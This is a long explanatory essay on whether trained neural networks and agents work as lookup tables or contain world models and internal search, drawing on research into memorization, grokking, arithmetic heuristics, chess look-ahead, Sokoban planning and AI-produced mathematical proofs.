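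These can be the same loop, although Cross says they must be distinct. A machine that takes one action after an even number of symbols and another after an odd number needs only two states, and it alternates between them. Each action follows infinitely many inputs, but there is only one loop unless it is counted once for each action. The proof does show that the machine must have some way of treating infinitely many inputs alike besides the table's single default state.

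This is much less than a search or a model of the world. Imagine a row of squares with a charging dock at the left end, behind a door next to square 1. A robot's program is "push on square 1, otherwise go left". It reaches the dock from every square, whereas always going left never opens the door and always pushing works only from square 1. Most people would call this program a very small table, with one row and a default. By the theorem it is not a table, because infinitely many histories end on square 1, but the theorem excludes only tables whose rows contain the whole history, including the starting point. It wouldn't exclude the stick table from the earlier sections either, because that table's rows contain only pile sizes.

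The result also requires infinitely many environments. Nobody can observe a growth rate in a finite number of tests. In a world with at most 1,000 piles, a large enough table does as well as any other policy. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* presents the result as a starting point and suggests that stronger assumptions about the environment might force a policy to contain something like a world model or a search process.

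### Reading a model of the world from a policy

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem about world models that makes no assumption about a system's insides. They consider a world with finitely many states, in which an agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities never change. The agent receives goals made up of several steps, or a choice between such goals. It must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible policy, on all goals with up to n steps. Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The theorem says that anyone who can query the policy can work out an estimate of P whose error is at most

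$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If P is 0.75, n is 100 and δ is 0.1, for example, the estimate is off by at most 0.065.

The method is to offer the agent bets. Suppose a robot can press a lift button that works three times out of four. It will press the button ten times, but first it must choose between two goals: that the button works at most r times, or that it works more than r times. Its first action shows which it has chosen. For r = 7, the chance of more than seven successes is about 53%, so a robot that plays well chooses "more". For r = 8, the chance of at most eight is about 76%, so it chooses "at most". From the switch at r = 8, an observer can infer that the button works roughly eight times in ten. With a hundred presses, the robot switches at r = 75.

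Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on a trained agent in a random world with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, so it did not meet the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem applies only to goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues proved that when an agent must reach its goal in the next step, even a perfect policy need not reveal anything about the probabilities. They also argue that people misread an older result, the good regulator theorem of 1970, which is often cited as proof that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. They argue it shows only that such a controller always responds to the same state in the same way, which is also true of a controller that takes the same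 action in every state.

A lookup table can meet the conditions of the new theorem. For the lift button, it has a row for each r from 0 to 10. The rows for 0 to 7 contain "more", and the rows for 8 to 10 contain "at most". The number of rows before the answer changes encodes the robot's estimate. The world in the experiment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 such probabilities, including those that are zero. With a hundred trials for each, the table needs 202,000 rows for the opening moves alone, while a planner could store 2,000 numbers.

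Whether this table contains a world model depends on the definition, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term is still surprisingly ambiguous. Richens and colleagues count any sufficiently accurate approximation of the probabilities as a world model. One can calculate such an approximation from the rows, so the table contains a world model in their sense. They add that their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses the model, for instance to plan.

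The observer's program turns the table's rows into a probability, but the table doesn't use that probability. If someone changes the planner's number for the lift button from 0.75 to 0.25, every plan that involves the button changes. The table has no such number, and changing one row leaves the others as they were. The theorem therefore doesn't solve the agent-structure problem, for which Wentworth and Altair want a world model that works as a part of the agent.

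The theorem also doesn't show that the agent learned anything, although the paper's abstract says that it must have. If someone filled in the table by flipping coins and it happened to be perfect, an observer could extract the same probabilities from it. The conference version of the paper was titled *General agents need world models*, but "contain" describes the result better than "need".

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to worlds that they can't fully observe. Even an agent in a world where every state looks the same can meet the conditions. Cifuentes explains that such an agent can choose its first action correctly and then move at random, because with unlimited time it will eventually make all the required attempts. Everything the observer learns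 about the world comes from that first choice. The agent needs the right answer to each bet, which a table can supply.

A related result measures how much a policy reveals when the goal is simply to collect reward. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers a world with n states and m actions, in which the observer initially treats all possible sets of probabilities as equally likely. Learning which policy is best then gives the observer

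$$n \log_2 m$$

bits of information about the world. With 25 states and four actions, this is 50 bits, exactly the space that a table needs to store one of four actions for each state.

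## What trained networks store and what they compute

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts which token comes next. If its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and it reads 1,000 of them at a time, the number of possible inputs is

$$50{,}000^{1000} \approx 10^{4699}$$

A large model has perhaps 10¹² parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. There are 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possible inputs that are only three tokens long, so a language model couldn't be a lookup table with a row for each input even if each parameter could hold a complete row.

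A trained network could still work largely by lookup if its rows held smaller things, such as facts, common phrases or sums of small numbers, and it combined these into answers. Researchers have studied how far this is true by measuring how much networks store and tracing how they calculate.

### How much a network can hold

When a language model correctly answers a question, such as what 2¹⁰⁰ is, it may have stored the answer during training or it may compute it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, avoided this ambiguity by training small language models on random tokens. These tokens have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only if it has stored something about them. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, which gives 11 bits of information per token and 704 per sequence.

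To count the stored bits, they compared the length of the data with and without the model's help. If the model gives a token probability p, writing that token down takes log₂(1/p) bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit instead of 11, so the model has stored the other ten. For N sequences of S tokens from a vocabulary of V, the total is

$$\text{bits memorized} = N S \log_2 V - \sum \log_2 \frac{1}{p}$$

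where the sum runs over every token in the data.

As the researchers added sequences, this total rose and then levelled off. One model with 3.7 million parameters stopped at about 13 million bits, equivalent to about 18,500 sequences. The limits for models of other sizes were roughly proportional to their parameter counts, and the overall estimate was 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8, so most of the extra precision held no data.

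The models in this experiment had at most 20 million parameters. If the rate also holds for one of Meta's Llama 3 models, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, that model could store about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 training tokens. An English word carries about five bits, so the model could then have stored only a small fraction of its training text.

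Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with real web text, where patterns in one passage help to predict another. The models memorized small collections. Once a collection contained more information than a model could hold, the model's predictions of new text began to improve, possibly because a network with no room left for separate passages has to use the same parameters for many of them. With large enough collections, the models completed training passages no more often than new ones, so completions were no longer evidence of memorization.

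However, published language models do reproduce some of their training text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) tested a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters on passages from its training data, and the model completed 40% of them correctly. A GPT-2 model of similar size, trained on other text from the internet, completed about 6%. GPT-2's score is an estimate of how many passages a model could guess without having seen them, so GPT-Neo must have stored most of the others it completed. The two studies may differ because some passages occur on the web many times, and Morris and colleagues had removed duplicates.

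Facts are the clearest case of storage. Nobody can work out the year of Mozart's birth from general principles, so any system that can state it must store it. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) measured this with invented facts and found that models could store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which the paper estimates is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Rarer facts need larger models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorizing every fact in the database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. The paper also uses the facts a model can recall to estimate its number of parameters when the developer keeps that number secret, since the capacity for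 facts grows with size.

A stored fact still differs from a row in a table of inputs. People can ask for Mozart's year of birth in thousands of ways, and the same fact answers all of them. The model must somehow recognize which fact a question calls for, and the capacity figures don't show how.

Networks might also store common phrases. An n-gram table lists short runs of words with the words that tend to follow them. *Understanding transformers via ngram statistics* found that rules based on such tables matched up to 79% of a model's top predictions on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. However, the researchers matched a rule to each prediction after the model had made it, and with many rules available, one will often fit. The result therefore doesn't provide a way to tell in advance which rule the model will follow.

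### A network that stopped memorizing

Researchers have traced the whole calculation a trained network performs for one small task, addition modulo 113. In this arithmetic, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 50 is 37. A table with 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries, one for each pair of numbers, would cover the task completely. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on about 3,800 of these pairs and tested it on the rest (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023).

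The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it quite suddenly got nearly all of the others right too, a delayed jump that researchers call "grokking". A table of the training pairs would have had no entries for the other pairs, so its answers there would have been guesses, each with one chance in 113 of being right. Also looking up each pair in reverse order would have raised its accuracy on them to only about 30%, because the training data contained the reversed version of about three in ten.

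The trained network adds by rotation. It treats a number a as a turn through the angle wa, where

$$w = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

and k is a whole number. Turning through wa and then through wb is the same as turning through w(a + b), and complete turns make no difference, which is exactly what addition modulo 113 requires. The network stores the cosine and sine of wa for each number a. It then combines the values for the two numbers using a formula from school trigonometry,

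$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

and a similar one for the sine. Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score of

$$\cos w(a+b-c)$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer.

With a single value of k, the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998, so a small error could change the result. The network adds the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

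Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. Its performance fell to chance when they removed the five frequencies from its output, but its errors became smaller when they removed everything else. This is much stronger evidence than a good score on the test pairs, because it shows that the network's answers depend on the rotations.

The network still uses a table to look up the cosines and sines of each number. The table has 113 rows of ten values, so the network stores 1,130 values instead of 12,769 and calculates the rest.

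At first, though, the network memorized its training pairs. The rotations played no part in its answers for the first 1,400 passes. They gradually took over during the next 8,000, while its results on both the training pairs and the test pairs hardly changed. Then the network shed what it had memorized, and its results on the test pairs improved sharply. Until about the 9,400th of its 40,000 passes, someone who saw just its answers would have thought it had only memorized its examples.

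The main cause of the change seems to be weight decay, a common training technique that steadily pulls every parameter towards zero. The rotations give the right answers with smaller parameters than memorization needs, so weight decay favors them. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never learned to generalize. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise describes the network as containing a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one, and says the switch happens because the generalizing circuit is more efficient. Lack of room can't explain the change, because the network has about 227,000 parameters and at 3.6 bits each could have stored the complete table of 12,769 answers nine times over.

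Training therefore doesn't always produce the smallest table that fits, or the same rule. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that earlier work had found that changing the training settings could produce a different mechanism for the same task. Simpler networks without the transformer's attention mechanism used every available frequency, which would be 56 for addition modulo 113, while transformers used far fewer.

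### Sums from many small rules

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, and what they learn is less tidy. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four models, mainly Llama3-8B, which reads every number up to 1,000 as one token. There are 501,501 possible additions in which both numbers and their sum stay within that range.

The researchers ran the model on one problem, such as 226 − 68, and on another, such as 21 + 17, and recorded the activity of each part of the network. Then they ran the first problem again with one part's activity copied from the second. If the model's answer shifted towards 38, the answer to the second problem, that part mattered. The parts they found this way accounted for 96% of the model's performance on problems it had answered correctly. Within those parts, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers accounted for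 most of that performance, or about 3,200 neurons for each of the four operations.

Each neuron resembles a row in a table, in that it responds to a pattern and makes certain outputs more likely. For example, one neuron responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers lies in a certain range. Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91% of the 3,200 neurons to rules like these, which they call heuristics.

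These rules can give the answer only in combination. Suppose a second neuron raises the scores of results ending in 8. Between 150 and 180, this leaves 158, 168 and 178. If a third neuron raises the scores of numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by three, only 158 satisfies all three rules. The real model adds up many small contributions of this kind and outputs the number with the highest total.

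When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%. Accuracy stayed above zero because other rules still supported the right answer. When the model made mistakes with all its neurons on, plenty of rules applied, but they gave the right answer slightly less support in total. A program that adds digit by digit doesn't fail in this way.

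"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" concludes that the model uses a "bag of heuristics" rather than a proper algorithm or memorized answers. Having only 3,200 neurons for 501,501 sums doesn't rule out a lookup table, because each neuron has thousands of parameters and together they could easily store the sums. The better evidence against a table is that single neurons respond to whole families of problems, and that removing those neurons makes the model worse at those families.

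Pythia-6.9B's developers saved copies of the model throughout training. In the earliest copy that could do arithmetic well, the heuristics already produced most of the correct answers, and later training gradually added more heuristics. There is no sign that language models first memorize sums and later replace them with a rule, as the modular addition network did.

Other research that the paper discusses found rotation-like features in language models too, specifically ones with extra training on addition. Nikankin and colleagues regard these features as one part of a larger mixture. They also note that people chose the categories of rules, so the categories may miss patterns that people don't easily recognize, and that models which read numbers one digit at a time may work differently. Their problems required an immediate answer, whereas a model that writes out its working can break a large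 multiplication into small ones and carry the results forward.

So the network in this case contains something like a table, but each row is a partial rule that applies to thousands of inputs. The network generalizes further than a table of sums would, but less reliably than an algorithm would.

### A table of circuits

In 2026, some AI safety writers generalized this picture to everything a language model does. In their view, the model is a giant lookup table of shallow circuits. Each circuit does a small job, such as recalling a fact or recognizing a range of numbers, in a few steps. The network selects the circuits that suit the input and combines their results. They meant this to explain why current models can do so much without pursuing a goal as single-mindedly as earlier writers feared.

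The view also leads to optimism about alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, because a circuit with only a few steps seems too simple to have harmful aims. If a model consists of such circuits, developers could strengthen the useful ones, weaken the harmful ones and, with enough computing power, check nearly all of them.

Simple parts can make up almost anything. A NAND gate, an electronic component that outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1, has no aims, but engineers can build any computer from NAND gates, including one that runs a chess program. Inspecting the gates one by one would never reveal that the machine was trying to win. Checking combinations of circuits is also far harder than checking individual circuits. A model with a quadrillion circuits would have about 5 × 10²⁹ pairs of them, and far more groups of three or more.

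An aligned circuit is also hard to define. A circuit that adds two numbers does the same thing for an honest accountant as for an embezzler. Whether its use is harmful depends on what the rest of the model does with the sum. Even if training corrected every harmful combination of circuits that occurred in the training data, new situations could combine circuits that had never been used together.

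The shallow circuits themselves are plausible, given what researchers have found in arithmetic. But human thoughts may also come from fairly crude mechanisms, and human working memory is small, yet people make long and complicated plans. The depth of the parts says little about what the whole system can pursue, especially if it can feed its own output back in. (A Turing machine, after all, does everything by looking up one row at a time.)

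### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, an essay Cunningham published in April 2026, proposes that a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. This is a claim about the model's performance, not about its circuits. Language models have seen far more examples than any person, but generalize less well from them. A task's rarity should therefore matter more, relative to its difficulty, for a model than for a person.

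The essay compares chess with "chmess", a version with slightly different rules. A typical person would be somewhat better at chess than at chmess, but a language model should be much better at chess, because so much of its skill comes from imitating games people have played. The stick table and the remainder rule have the same weakness when the legal moves change.

Under this theory, the model only needs to have seen something similar, so it isn't strictly a lookup table. The theory also allows it to handle a rare task by breaking it into common ones. For example, probably nobody had ever asked for the product of 132 and 832 together with the capital of Bolivia, but multiplying and naming capitals are both common tasks.

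Long tasks should then be harder because they have more parts, and any one of them might be unfamiliar. If a proportion q of all subtasks is familiar and they occur independently, the chance that a task with n parts contains nothing unfamiliar is

$$q^n$$

If q is 99%, this is about 90% for ten parts, 37% for a hundred and less than 1% for five hundred. A person who generalized better could handle some of the unfamiliar parts, so their chance of success would fall less as tasks grew longer.

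How much the theory rules out depends on what "sufficiently similar" means. If the only way to tell whether a task is similar to the training data is to see whether the model succeeds, the theory is true by definition, so it needs a measure of similarity that can be applied beforehand. The choice of measure matters for the modular addition network, because none of its 8,900 test pairs was in its training data, but each was the same kind of problem as the training pairs. The network went from failing on most of the test pairs to getting nearly all of them right without seeing any new examples. The similarity between the two sets didn't change, so it can't explain the improvement.

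### Proofs that were in no training set

New mathematics is a harder test, because no training set contains a proof that nobody has found. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that a few years ago people mocked leading models for failing to multiply numbers consistently. In the second half of 2026, AI systems solved dozens of open problems. Of the 100 problems that mathematical papers mention most often, 32 were solved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed.

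The largest single release came from OpenAI on October 6. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them. The model solved 63% of these completely and special cases of another 27%. Most of the results were general proofs, and only 78 were counterexamples, which one might find by trying many cases. One 199-page proof, confirmed by a machine-checked version, showed that the function in the Riemann hypothesis has no zeros in a large region where nobody had been able to rule them out.

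These results refute the simplest form of the table view, in which a model can only return stored answers. A correct proof of that length can't be a lucky guess, and there was no finished proof to retrieve. The results also weaken the argument that progress was about to level off because the circuits were shallow.

A defender of the lookup table theory can reply that the proofs consist of familiar steps, and some evidence supports this. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick, which replaces a geometric space with a related object from another branch of mathematics. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work in another paper. OpenAI's model used the trick and both papers in solving two problems that Sauer says could hardly be further apart. The 199-page proof also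 partly fits this description. Leech and colleagues note that it contains a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers such as primes, but that its stated contribution is making two existing methods compatible.

According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says that a single agent produced almost every result from a single prompt. People therefore didn't break those problems into steps for the model, and if the proofs are combinations of known steps, the model found the combinations itself.

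Other proofs are harder to describe in this way. OpenAI's release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the first impressions of Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. Moshkovitz thought the proof used a completely new code (a way of encoding information so that a few checks reveal errors). It was neither of the two codes that specialists would have expected, nor the more natural one that Moshkovitz still hopes might work. The individual steps of the argument may be familiar, but the model could not have looked up the code they depend on.

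Mathematicians have also learned methods from AI proofs. In May 2026, OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that human researchers adapted the technique within a week and disproved another major conjecture with it. This suggests that the method was not already in common use for such problems. Terence Tao told Nature that another AI solution had implicitly established a link between numbers and probability.

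Decomposition can save the theory only if the pieces are fairly large. Every formal proof breaks down into steps that follow a short list of logical rules, and a proof checker such as Lean verifies that each step does. All mathematics consists of familiar steps in this sense, but that doesn't explain why some problems stayed open for a century.

The difficult part is choosing the steps. Suppose a proof takes 30 steps and there are 20 familiar moves to choose from at each. The number of possible sequences is

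$$20^{30} \approx 10^{39}$$

Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that the model used between 1 and 20 million tokens for each result. Even if it had tried one whole sequence per token, it would have covered almost none of the possible sequences. It must have been good at picking promising moves in situations that no one had met before. One can call this ability a table of heuristics, like the ones for arithmetic, but using such a table in new situations is what people usually mean by generalizing.

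The comparative part of the theory may still be right. The problems that papers mention most often also have the largest literature, full of partial results and failed attempts, so they are difficult but not entirely unfamiliar. The model also made no reported progress on about nine tenths of the problems it received, although people hadn't solved those either. A fair test would compare equally difficult problems from well-studied and neglected fields, and check whether models' performance drops more than people's in the neglected ones. Chess and chmess would allow a similar comparison, provided the developers hadn't trained the model on both.

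Some kinds of mathematical work may be rarer in the training data than proofs. In August, The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math* quoted Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company's Astra model wasn't building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting conjectures. Brown also said that OpenAI had tried other major problems without success so far. Within three months the Riemann hypothesis was proved, so what models haven't yet done is weak evidence of a permanent limit.

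The finished proofs contain little information about how the model chose its steps. OpenAI released its prompts for only ten of the problems, along with condensed summaries of the model's attempts at them. For the rest, outsiders can't tell whether the model compared many approaches before finding one that worked, or went almost directly to the right one.

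## Whether trained networks search when they run

Researchers can't tell from the proofs whether a model searched for them, but they can examine the internals of smaller networks. Chess is the best place to start because people fully understand how ordinary chess programs search, so they can compare a network that has learned from such a program with the program itself.

### Copying a chess engine

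Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of a searching program's skill a network could learn. They took 10 million human games, containing about 530 million different positions, from the chess website Lichess. The chess program Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position, estimating the chance of winning. This produced 15.3 billion values and would take a single processor about 24 years. The researchers then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict these values.

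The largest network can't have stored all the values in its training data. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it has room for about a billion bits, or one bit for every 16 values. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.33% of the puzzles started from a position in the training data.

In fast games on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895 against people, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids the word "grandmaster" for such networks because online ratings are well above ratings from over-the-board games, and nobody has tested the networks in slow games.

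The gap to Stockfish is easier to interpret. In a tournament among programs, the network scored 2299, and Stockfish, with the same 50 milliseconds per move that it had used to label the data, scored 2711. Under the usual rating formula, the weaker side should then win a share of the points equal to

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{412/400}} \approx 0.09$$

or about 9%. The network had amortized a good part of Stockfish's search, but far from all of it.

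To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest value. This is a search one move deep, like the one a program makes when it plays from Böck's Connect Four table. It has a similar weakness, because when many moves win, their values are all near 100%, and the program can drift from one winning plan to another without finishing the game. Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by letting Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them looked certain to win.

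Newer networks do better even when they don't compare values. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of 191 million parameters trained on games that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that combines a network with a tree search, played against itself. The network ranks all the moves in a single pass. By playing its top move, it reached a rating of 2374, compared with 2299 on the same scale for Ruoss and colleagues' largest network, and it used about one fifty-sixth of the computation. Running it once for every legal move and comparing the values raised the rating to 2466.

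Adding an explicit search still makes a chess network play much better. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, an earlier Leela network had an Elo rating of 2292 when it played its top move and 2858 when a tree search of 400 simulated continuations guided its choice.

### Future moves inside the network

A single pass could still contain its own search, carried out from layer to layer. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for one in a 15-layer Leela network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The network keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores about a particular square. The team used 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black must take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

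If the network looks ahead, it should store something about the rook's move while it is still choosing the knight's. To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position that altered the strong network's choice but hardly affected the weaker one's. As in the arithmetic experiments, they copied activity between runs. They took it from the run on the changed position and put it into the run on the original, one square and one layer at a time. They measured the effect in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the right move.

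Copying the square where the third move would land (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88 in the tenth layer. A move that started at 50% would fall to

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{1.88}} \approx 13\%$$

For each puzzle, they also took the largest effect from any square other than the changed one and the landing squares of the first and third moves. These effects averaged only 0.55, which would lower a move's probability from 50% to about 37%.

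The second experiment concerned attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between positions, which here are squares. One head in a late layer often carried information from the third move's square to the first move's square. The head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 connections between squares. Cutting only the connection between those two moves' squares lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, and typically did much more damage than cutting the other 4,095 together.

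Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe, a small separate model that predicts a fact from a network's activity. It identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe was only 15% accurate on a network with random parameters, so the information came mainly from Leela's training. The 92% figure covers only puzzles that Leela had solved and that have a single best line.

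A probe alone would be weak evidence, because an observer can also read an accurate probability from the lift-button table, which never uses that probability. The other two experiments show that Leela's network does use the future move. They don't show that it compares different lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues say they did not test. The network might instead recognize "knight to g6, then rook to h4" as one familiar pattern, with the third move stored as part of it.

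### Two lines at once

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested the same network for look-ahead to later moves. It found clear signs of the fifth move and faint signs of the seventh, counting each player's moves separately. The head that carried information back from the third move sometimes also did so from the fifth and seventh, when the moves were arranged similarly on the board. This is evidence against the network storing each combination as a separate pattern, because one mechanism serves different stages of a line.

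Cruz also collected 609 positions with two good first moves, which begin lines A and B. The network gave each move a probability of about a half. Disturbing the network's activity on the square of B's third move often raised the probability of A's first move, and vice versa. Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers both lines.

The result shows that the score of each first move depends on what would come later. It is weaker evidence that the network weighs the lines against each other, because the probabilities of all moves must add up to one. If A and B share nearly all of the probability, anything that lowers B's probability raises A's. Cruz accepts that the experiments can't settle whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

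Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, split the activity of a newer Leela network into simpler features and traced which of them affected which moves. Candidate moves had largely separate pathways that ran in parallel. In one position, White could give checkmate at once by taking a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a quieter pawn capture 35.8%. Lin and colleagues traced the checkmate's lower probability to features that overweighted defence around one of White's own pawns.

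A program that searched one move deep and recognized checkmate could not make this mistake. The network seems to use a looser process, in which many features, some of them about future moves, add support for each candidate move, and the network chooses the one with the most support.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found many more such cases in the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. They worked out which move the network would play if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the right move first but the final output did not. When they repeated the earlier experiments on these puzzles, they found that the look-ahead was working normally. Later layers had replaced the right move, usually a sacrifice or a check, with a safer one.

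Leela's network has a second output, which estimates the result of the game from a given position. In 97% of these puzzles, this output rated the position after the right move above the position after the move the network chose. Comparing the two ratings would therefore have favored the right move in those cases, but the network did not reliably make that comparison in a single pass.

When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activity in one late layer away from safe play, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way. So look-ahead is one influence on the network's choice of move, but learned preferences can override it.

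### Plans in a box-pushing game

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Earlier researchers had trained an agent to play Sokoban by rewarding success, without giving it a planner or a separate model of the game. The agent played as if it planned, and it did better with extra time to compute.

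In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model-free agent plans. They define a planning agent as one that forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. Planning in this sense is closer to search than look-ahead is, because an agent could look ahead by representing its next five moves without evaluating them.

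They trained probes to predict two things for each square of the eight-by-eight board: the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each prediction was up, down, left, right or never. The probes used only the agent's activity at that square, yet they did far better than probes given the board itself. When drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

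The paths changed as the agent computed. In one example, the agent formed a short route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it switched a box to a different target. Several paths grew at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, which Bush and colleagues compare to a search that starts from both ends. By changing the activity that represented a plan, they could also make the agent form and carry out a different one.

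This is the strongest evidence of internal search in any of these networks, because the agent replaces one candidate with a better one. However, the agent mostly repairs a single plan, and the descriptions of how it evaluates plans come from examples. An agent can fix blocked routes without scoring two complete plans and choosing the one with the higher score.

The agent also has an advantage over Leela's network because it runs through its three layers three times before each move and retains its internal state between moves. It can therefore keep and improve a plan over many rounds. Leela's network can't return to an earlier layer within a single pass.

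### Choosing a rhyme early

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found that a language model represented words it might write later. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model had written any of the second line.

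When the researchers suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", although "green" didn't rhyme. The model's early choice of the last word therefore shaped the words before it.

The model represented two candidate rhymes at once, which is more than a single future step. But the experiment doesn't show that it worked out how a line ending in each word would read and then compared the two lines. "Habit" may have been the next most strongly associated rhyme, which the model used once "rabbit" was gone.

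### Searching in writing

A language model can also search across many passes by writing its reasoning down. In one pass, information goes through a fixed number of layers, say 100. Later passes can reuse activity from earlier ones, but only by carrying it from lower layers to higher ones, so a chain of steps that relies on this activity ends at the top layer, however long the text.

Writing a token removes this limit, because the token enters the next pass at the bottom. If a network has L layers and writes T tokens, the longest possible chain grows from L layers to

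$$L \times T$$

A model with 100 layers that generates 5,000 tokens can run up to 500,000 layer computations in sequence. Each time the computation returns from the last layer to the first, it passes through a single token, which carries less than 16 bits if the vocabulary has 50,000 entries. The model therefore has to put whatever it needs to carry back into words, much as a Turing machine has to write its intermediate results on the tape.

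Suppose a model has to play the stick game from 19 sticks, under an unfamiliar rule that lets players take up to four. It might write that taking three leaves 16, that the opponent can then take one and leave 15, and that 15 is lost for the player to move. It then rejects three, tries four, sees that this leaves the opponent with 15, and plays four. The model may produce each sentence from habits of arithmetic and game talk learned in training, without searching. But in writing them all, it generates candidate moves and compares them by a standard before it outputs one, so the whole process is a search.

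This is true only if the answer depends on the written steps, which it wouldn't in a response table that printed the same text. One way to test this is to edit the text so that taking four appears to lose, then see whether the model chooses a different move.

Trying and checking can add a great deal. If each attempt has probability p of success, the attempts are independent, and the model always recognizes a correct answer, then the chance of success within k attempts is

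$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

For p = 0.05 and k = 50, this is about 92%. A model gains much less if it keeps making the same mistake or accepts wrong answers. Chess is an example where writing alone isn't enough. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), no language model was known by April 2026 to have reached competition-level chess by reasoning in words, although much smaller networks played strongly in a single pass.

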